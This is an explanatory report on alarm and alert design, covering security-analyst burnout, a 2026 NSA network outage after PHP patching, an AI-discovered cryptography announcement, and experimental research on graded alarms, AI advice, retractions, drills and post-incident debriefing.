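In the posts, exhaustion accompanied almost any complaint about staffing or workload. Mental distance had no detectable connection with operational problems, but posts that showed only this symptom mentioned leaving about twice as often as posts that showed only a different one. If the same is true of analysts in general, fewer alerts might leave them less tired without persuading many of them to stay. The finding about mental distance needs confirmation, because the two people who checked the AI's labels agreed on that symptom much less often than on exhaustion.

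Surveys give higher figures but have weaknesses of their own. Mehjabin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arora and Hastings in which 44 percent of 50 practitioners reported severe work-related stress and burnout. That is 22 people, and even if the 50 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 30 to 58 percent. In a larger 2025 survey by ISC2, an organization that certifies security professionals, 48 percent said keeping up with new threats and technologies exhausted them, and 47 percent said their workload overwhelmed them.

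These figures don't isolate the effect of alerts, a limitation they share with the research on nurses' burnout. The closest evidence comes from Nepal and colleagues, who studied people who respond to attacks and found that the unpredictable timing of incidents was a leading source of stress. They also linked burnout to poor sleep and the demands of the job. A team that expects an alarm at any hour may therefore feel strain even in a quiet week.

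### A patch that disrupted the NSA

The response to a true report can also do harm. On 17 November 2026, the internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages began to fail. The disruption lasted three days, and the agency closed its campus to most employees on the first evening.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's internal network outage on repairs to PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. He said some systems did not come back up as expected after patching, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Officials said the outage was not a cyberattack and was unrelated to recent failures affecting Microsoft products, air travel and online banking.

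The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), presents the outage as a side effect of the rush to repair flaws that AI has found, but the evidence for this is incomplete. During the outage, Matishak reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw. Clayton's remark also does not show whether the agency hurried or skipped any tests. The outage shows that a repair can disable a network, but not that an AI's warning caused anyone to act rashly.

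A hurried repair can be the right choice. Suppose a week of testing would lower the chance of an outage from 5 percent to 1 percent, and a successful attack would do ten times as much harm as an outage. Waiting would then make sense only if the chance of a successful attack during that week was below 0.4 percent (0.04 ÷ 10). The figures are invented, but they show why a security team should usually patch at once if attackers are already using a flaw, and test first if an attack is unlikely.

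### The cryptography announcement

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

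The companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these newer standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

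They had told the US government before the public and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also did not indicate how much time or computing power an attack would need, which is what a security team would most want to know.

The government's warnings were hard to interpret. The three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible, because an attack that is impractical today could still threaten secrets that must stay safe for decades.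 But someone who read only one of the notices could have been left too calm or too frightened.

The agencies had no product to promote, so their warnings lend some support to the companies' claim. But the warnings are not independent confirmation, because the government learned of the weaknesses from the companies. The companies did not say whether officials had checked the mathematics.

Investors had to react without knowing which algorithms were weak. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that an owner has authorized a payment, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect this kind of cryptography. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports a sharp fall in bitcoin's price. According to The Rupture Brief, a small newsletter, the price also rose briefly on 5 December, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost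 the gain by mid-afternoon. The two accounts may cover different hours. Neither price move is a good guide to how serious the weaknesses are, because traders knew no more about them than anyone else.

### Acting on a claim that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easier to check. Anyone could run it in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES attack only made an existing kind of attack faster, so experts had to study the argument. A computer-checked proof can help, but someone still has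 to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Outsiders could not make either kind of check in December, but it would still have been a mistake to dismiss the announcement because Brooks's discovery had been false. The only support for Brooks's discovery came from a chatbot, whereas two companies had found weaknesses separately and the US government took them seriously enough to issue warnings. The companies were also bringing forward a large and costly change to their own systems, which is better evidence that they believed the claim than their written statements are.

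Most security teams do not need to know whether the announcement is exaggerated before acting. They would eventually have to adopt the post-quantum standards anyway because of quantum computers, so starting sooner would not be wasted effort. The main risk is that a rushed change breaks something, as the PHP patches did at the NSA. A team can reduce that risk by first listing where it uses the older cryptography, then testing each replacement, starting with the systems that hold the secrets it must protect longest.

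If the weakness is practical, outsiders could also test it quickly with a challenge like the puzzles an expert sent Brooks, without learning the method. For digital signatures, a cryptographer could choose a message and ask the companies to sign it with a key they do not have. A public test would reveal which algorithm is weak, but a government agency could run it privately and publish only the result. If the discovery only somewhat reduces the computation needed for an attack that is still impractical, the companies cannot demonstrate it this way, and outsiders will have to rely on the experts who have seen the mathematics.

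## How to word, time and withdraw an alarming verdict

An operator who is told only that a disaster is happening must work out how likely the alarm is to be right, what evidence supports it and how long there is to decide. Designers can put this information in the message, and managers can prepare operators to use it. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mostly on students and members of the public doing tasks far less serious than a real emergency. The only evidence for other measures comes from accidents.

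### Grades of likelihood

Unlike an ordinary alarm, which is either on or off, a graded alarm shows the operator how likely the reported event is, for example with an amber light for "possible" and a red one for "probable". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested graded alarms on only four people, who had to do a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. They found that the grades could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

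Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin later ran larger tests in a simulated chemical plant. In one, 60 participants ordered supplies while an alarm system checked the product. The ordinary system showed a red light and the words "molecular weight is too high". The graded system kept this alarm for the most likely faults and otherwise showed an amber light with "possibly too high". When participants had no way to check the alarms, they acted on about two-thirds of the ordinary ones. With the graded system, they acted on 99 percent of the red alarms and 31 percent of the amber ones, and made fewer wrong decisions overall.

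Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) then compared four systems with 59 participants, who again could not check the alarms:

| System | Share of alerts that were true | What most participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm, low threshold | 43% | Acted on some |
| Two grades of alert | 29% and 88% | Acted on some of the lower grade and nearly all of the higher |
| Three grades of alert | 18%, 50% and 88% | Ignored the lowest grade and acted on nearly all of the highest |
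| Ordinary alarm, high threshold | 69% | Acted on nearly all |

Participants whose alarm had three grades were better at telling real faults from false alarms than those with the ordinary low-threshold alarm. Two grades brought no significant improvement. The ordinary alarm with a high threshold produced the best results. On its own it missed more faults than the others, but people trusted it enough to act on nearly every alarm, so the person and machine together missed the fewest.

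That result supports removing weak alarms, but it may not hold for disasters. Faults occurred in 30 percent of the checks, and participants had practised with feedback on every mistake. A missile-warning crew sees real attacks far less often and doesn't get such feedback. Designers of these systems also have good reason to avoid a high alarm threshold, because operators can't respond to an attack that the system doesn't report.

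Other tests give conflicting results on how many grades are best. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with three grades of alert. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no advantage for graded alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, though their grades showed the distance between aircraft, which is not quite the same as likelihood. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, people searching baggage images with graded advice did better as the AI's reliability rose from 70 to 80 percent, but worse when it rose to 90 percent. The researchers suggest that ambiguous grades distract people when the AI is nearly always right, but they tested only six people at each level of reliability, so the decline could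 easily be chance.

A grade helps only if it reflects how often alarms with that grade are true, and the "highest" rating on Petrov's screen probably did not. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which simulated how analysts sort security alerts, warns that users tend to take a high confidence score as a sign that the answer is correct, even when the score has little to do with the real risk. Designers can correct such scores by comparing them with the outcomes of thousands of past alarms. They cannot do this for nuclear missile attacks, because none has ever happened, so an exact percentage on a missile warning would be false precision.

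### What the alarm standards require

The main alarm standards also grade alarms, but by how serious and urgent the event would be. A top-priority alarm can therefore still be false most of the time, as many heart-monitor alarms are.

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 cover industrial plants. EEMUA 191 is a British guide that the industry association EEMUA updated in November 2024, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out their main targets for each operator's console:

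| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood (more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes) | Less than 1% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day or more | Fewer than 5 (ISA-18.2) or 10 (EEMUA 191) |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

The control room at Three Mile Island never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so it would have missed the fourth target even on an ordinary day.

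These figures come from engineering practice, not from trials. The IChemE Safety Centre explains the first figure by saying that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the process recover. It advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust the targets to their own conditions.

Companies often give too many alarms high priority. Hills examined alarm records at two companies and found that they used high priority five to six times as often as the standards advise, which would be roughly a quarter to a third of all alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former British safety inspector, describes how two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in 1994. Even if they had shared the work equally, each would have had a new alarm about every five seconds. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms appeared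 as high priority, so the label did not help the operators choose which alarms to deal with first.

The inspector's rule was that a signal should be an alarm only if it has a defined response. He also held that safety must not depend on a person responding to an alarm, because people can fail to notice it, misread its cause or act too late.

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, sets priorities by how badly a patient could be hurt and how soon. It also specifies the lights and sounds:

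| Priority | Example | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The patient could die at once | Red, flashing 1.4 to 2.8 times a second | 10 pulses |
| Medium | A reversible injury could soon follow | Yellow, flashing 0.4 to 0.8 times a second | 3 pulses |
| Low | Discomfort could soon follow | Cyan or yellow, steady | 1 or 2 pulses, or none |

A nurse can learn from these signals how quickly to check on the patient. To judge how likely the alarm is to be true, the nurse still needs to know how often alarms of that type have been true.

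Software can also help people handle a flood of alarms by naming its probable cause. In *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management* (Ung, 2025), 20 participants managed such floods in a simulated chemical plant. With an automated diagnosis, they understood the situation better, especially when the fault was complex, and spent less time scanning the list of alarms. In another experiment with 20 participants, the AI sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis. People then became slower and less accurate, and they kept following the AI even though they said they trusted it less.

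### Showing the evidence behind an alarm

Operators are less likely to ignore an unreliable alarm if they can check it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most ignored a substantial number. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this, even when checking took more effort, but adding another task affected how participants responded. A busy operator may therefore not look at the evidence even when it is easy to reach.

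In these laboratory tasks, a check could settle the matter, which is rarely possible in a control room. Checking also takes time from other work. In the Berlin experiment with 60 participants, those who could check alarms checked 92 percent of ordinary alarms but only 37 percent of the red alarms in the graded system. Those with the graded system did not make fewer mistakes about the alarms, but they completed more of their other work.

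Showing people several sources can do harm if the sources are not independent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 members of the public judged used-car prices with an AI system's help. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The same AI model produced all the verdicts, and the overall one was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

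| | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agreed, but participants did not see this | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Sources agreed, and participants saw this | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Sources disagreed, but participants did not see this | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Sources disagreed, and participants saw this | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement as confirmation, although in this experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. They still made better decisions overall, because the advice was usually right. If their behaviour stayed the same, the display would help only when more than about 58 percent of the verdicts were correct, the point where the 9.2-point gain on correct advice balances the 12.5-point loss on wrong advice. For rare disasters, where most alarms are false, the same display would make decisions worse.

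Seeing disagreement had almost no effect on participants, perhaps because nobody had told them what it meant. An alarm message should therefore report a missing confirmation and explain it, for example by stating whether the radar could have detected a missile yet.

An explanation of the AI's reasoning does not replace evidence. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports five experiments in which 1,403 students and personnel staff assessed job applicants. They often accepted wrong advice from the AI, and did so no less often when heatmaps or charts explained it. In the used-car experiment, written explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not help them spot wrong advice.

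### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's verdict first may interpret all the other evidence to fit it. One remedy is to have them record their own judgement before they see the verdict.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 members of the public in Spain. Participants read testimony about three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. There, 66.2 percent of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged after seeing it.

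Most of that advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's answer. Only 43.2 percent then gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2 percent of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 participants, people who had not yet seen a wrong AI assessment again judged better than those who had, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they accepted it. An organization that uses this method should therefore keep the first judgement and pass it on with the machine's verdict, because it may lose most of the benefit if it keeps only the final answer.

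Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried showing participants an AI's answer only when it differed from their own. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, and the AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. They reached 93.2 percent accuracy, which was barely above the AI alone and not significantly better than when they saw its answer from the start.

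When the AI was wrong, participants had already made the same mistake in 26 percent of cases, so no disagreement prompted a second look. In the other 74 percent, they kept their correct answer about 84 percent of the time. They therefore caught about 62 percent of the AI's errors (0.744 × 0.839). A person who judges first provides a useful second opinion but can make some of the same mistakes as the machine.

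Experts may also become too sceptical of the machine. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right, and found it less useful. They did not take longer overall.

It is practical for operators to judge the evidence before seeing the machine's verdict only if they have time and can understand the raw evidence. A safety officer can look at a camera image for a few seconds before seeing the label "gun". A Patriot crew with one minute to decide may have no time for a separate judgement, and few people could recognize a missile launch from unprocessed satellite data.

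### Calm or urgent wording

Urgent wording can save lives if the alarm is true and cause a disaster if it is false, so a fair test has to count both kinds of error.

In the Berlin experiments, participants lost the same number of points for repairing a good product as for letting a faulty one through. The word "possibly" and the amber light reduced unnecessary repairs, but they must also have caused participants to ignore some real faults, since participants could not tell which amber warnings were correct. The graded system still produced fewer mistakes, because participants acted on nearly every red alarm. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the colour, or from what participants had learned about how often each kind of warning was right.

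In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Salting cost money, but leaving a road untreated cost much more if it froze. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice to salt more often and made better decisions overall. A stated probability can convince people that a risk is worth acting on, so stating uncertainty need not make them passive. However, these participants heard no siren and could lose only points in a game.

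How urgent an alarm should sound depends on what people are supposed to do in response. Suppose, using invented figures, that urgent wording raises the share of true alarms that operators act on in time from 80 to 95 percent, and the share of false alarms they act on from 20 to 60 percent. If half of all alarms are true, urgent wording is better as long as missing a real event does more than 2.7 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm (0.40 ÷ 0.15). If only 1 percent are true, missing a real event has to do more than 264 times as much harm. The same wording could therefore be suitable for a smoke alarm but reckless for a missile warning.

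Designers can avoid part of this conflict by wording the message as an urgent request to check rather than an alarming conclusion. For example, it could read "Check the second sensor now" without claiming that an attack has begun. This will not work if there is nothing to check, or if people need every minute to take shelter.

HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, advises that the sound of an alarm should not startle operators or stop them from concentrating. A siren should therefore go silent once the operator acknowledges it.

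### Withdrawing an alarm

A retraction should reach everyone who received the alarm, through the same channel and at least as prominently. The evidence for this is mainly two failures. People in Hawaii waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones, and the principal at Kenwood High School missed a cancellation while enlarging the picture.

Walter and Tukachinsky's *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020) combined 32 studies and found that a correction usually leaves a small part of the false belief in place. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well after a delay, when people had heard the claim repeatedly, or when its source was credible. An official alarm that sounds several times before anyone withdraws it has all three disadvantages. This evidence is indirect,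 because the studies tested beliefs about news and invented events, and people may be more willing to give up a belief that they are about to die.

Organizations can write the retraction in advance and have the software send it to every address that received the alarm. On a screen, the retraction should replace the alarm, so that anyone who opens the old picture sees that reviewers have cancelled the alarm. The retraction should also explain what went wrong. Unlike "alert cancelled", "Sunlight set off the satellite's launch warning, and radar shows no missiles" gives people a reason to believe the correction.

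A retraction can be wrong, and people who have just relaxed may be slow to respond to a second warning. If staff suspect an error but have not confirmed it, they can say so at once with a message such as "This alarm may be false. We are checking and will update you in three minutes." The message also has to tell people whether to keep sheltering in the meantime, which depends on the danger.

### Rewriting "attack detected, reliability highest"

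A display like Petrov's could have used the same space for more useful information:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Heading | UNCONFIRMED: possible missile launches. Assess now. |
| Source | One satellite. All five reports come from the same sensor. |
| Likelihood | Low on this evidence alone. The signal resembles a launch, but every earlier attack alarm was false. |
| Missing confirmation | No independent source has confirmed a launch. Ground radars cannot detect missiles for about 15 more minutes. |
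| Time left | About 30 minutes until the earliest impact. Send a first assessment within 5 minutes. |
| Options | Report a false alarm, report an attack, or report "unconfirmed" and wait for radar. |

The five-minute deadline is invented, and the other times follow the rough figures for Soviet satellites and radars. The source line keeps an officer from counting five reports as five pieces of evidence. The last line lists waiting as an option, for the same reason that a president's list of strike plans should include "do not launch".

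The likelihood line is the hardest to justify. An attacker might begin with only a few missiles, and "low" could then delay the response to a real attack. The word would also lose its meaning if it appeared on every alarm, including those during an international crisis. Senior officers could set the starting estimate according to the political situation, but they might raise it too far when frightened. A cautious designer could leave out "low" and show only the record of past alarms.

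The display should change as evidence arrives. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 at first, and the radars would detect 95 percent of real attacks within 15 minutes. If they have detected nothing by then, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. The missing-confirmation line should then read, "Radars would probably have detected an attack by now and have found none." If the radars detect missiles, the heading should change at once and a different sound should play.

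Six lines may be too many for someone in shock. The heading and the options matter most, so they should be the largest. Nobody has tested this message. A proper test would involve showing trained officers both versions in simulations that include real attacks and false alarms, and counting late responses to the attacks as carefully as hasty responses to the false alarms.

### Practice, second opinions and permission to wait

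Practice with a machine's mistakes can make operators more careful. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 participants who managed faults in a simulated process plant. Those who experienced the computer's mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who were only warned about such mistakes. The training reduced the risk of following wrong advice but did not remove it. With so few participants, the experiment provides stronger evidence for more thorough checking than for fewer serious errors.

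Drills should include some alarms that turn out to be false and some that turn out to be real, because a crew that met only false ones would learn to dismiss them. Drill messages also need wording that nobody could mistake for a real alert, as the drill in Hawaii showed. Displays have to improve too, as in the US Navy's TADMUS programme, because an operator who has learned to doubt an alarm still needs information to test it.

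Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone, so a second person helps mainly by bringing different information or an independent judgement. A second officer should therefore look at the evidence before hearing the first one's opinion. This advice is based on the experiments on judging first, which tested people working with machines rather than with colleagues.

Giving operators permission to wait has even less experimental support. In the accidents, crews often acted under rules that favoured speed, such as the instruction to Patriot crews to "engage early". An organization can state in advance how long an operator may wait, which evidence to look for and what to do if none arrives. It should also promise not to punish a reasonable decision to wait that turns out badly. Waiting is right only when the delay does less harm than a mistaken action would, so a missile launcher and a public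 shelter warning need different rules.

### Support after an incident

Many organizations offer psychological debriefing after a frightening event. In a typical session, held within days, people describe what happened and how they felt, and a leader tells them about common reactions to stress. Trials have not shown that debriefing prevents lasting harm.

Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, reviewed 15 trials of single-session debriefing, mostly with individual victims of accidents or violence. Debriefing neither prevented post-traumatic stress disorder nor reduced distress. In one trial with burn patients, 26 percent of those debriefed had the disorder 13 months later, compared with 9 percent of the others. The debriefed patients had more severe burns and more distress from the start, which may explain part of the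 difference, so the trial suggests that debriefing could do harm but does not prove it.

Operators usually attend sessions as a group and have colleagues who went through the same event, and two trials are closer to that situation. Adler and colleagues (2008), in *A group randomized trial of critical incident stress debriefing provided to U.S. peacekeepers*, assigned platoons with a total of 952 soldiers to debriefing, a stress management class, or neither. Debriefing did not speed recovery. Among the soldiers who had faced the most stress, it was associated with slightly fewer symptoms than the class, but also with more alcohol problems. Tuckey and Scott (2014), in *Group Critical Incident Stress Debriefing with emergency services personnel*, studied 67 volunteer firefighters and found no effect on post-traumatic stress, though those who were debriefed later drank less than those who were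 only screened. The alcohol results conflict, so neither is a good basis for policy.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against offering psychologically focused debriefing to prevent or treat post-traumatic stress disorder. People often like these sessions, which may be why organizations keep them. The soldiers preferred debriefing to the stress class. But satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit, because most people recover without treatment and may credit whatever help they received.

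A technical review of the incident is still necessary, but managers should not require anyone to describe their feelings in it. They can relieve the operator from duty for the rest of the shift, explain what caused the alarm, and offer practical help and voluntary contact with a counsellor. They should check again after about a month, because an operator who still has nightmares or avoids the control room may need treatment such as trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, which has much better evidence behind it than emotional debriefing. Keeping any disciplinary inquiry separate from this support would also make operators more willing to admit that they need it.
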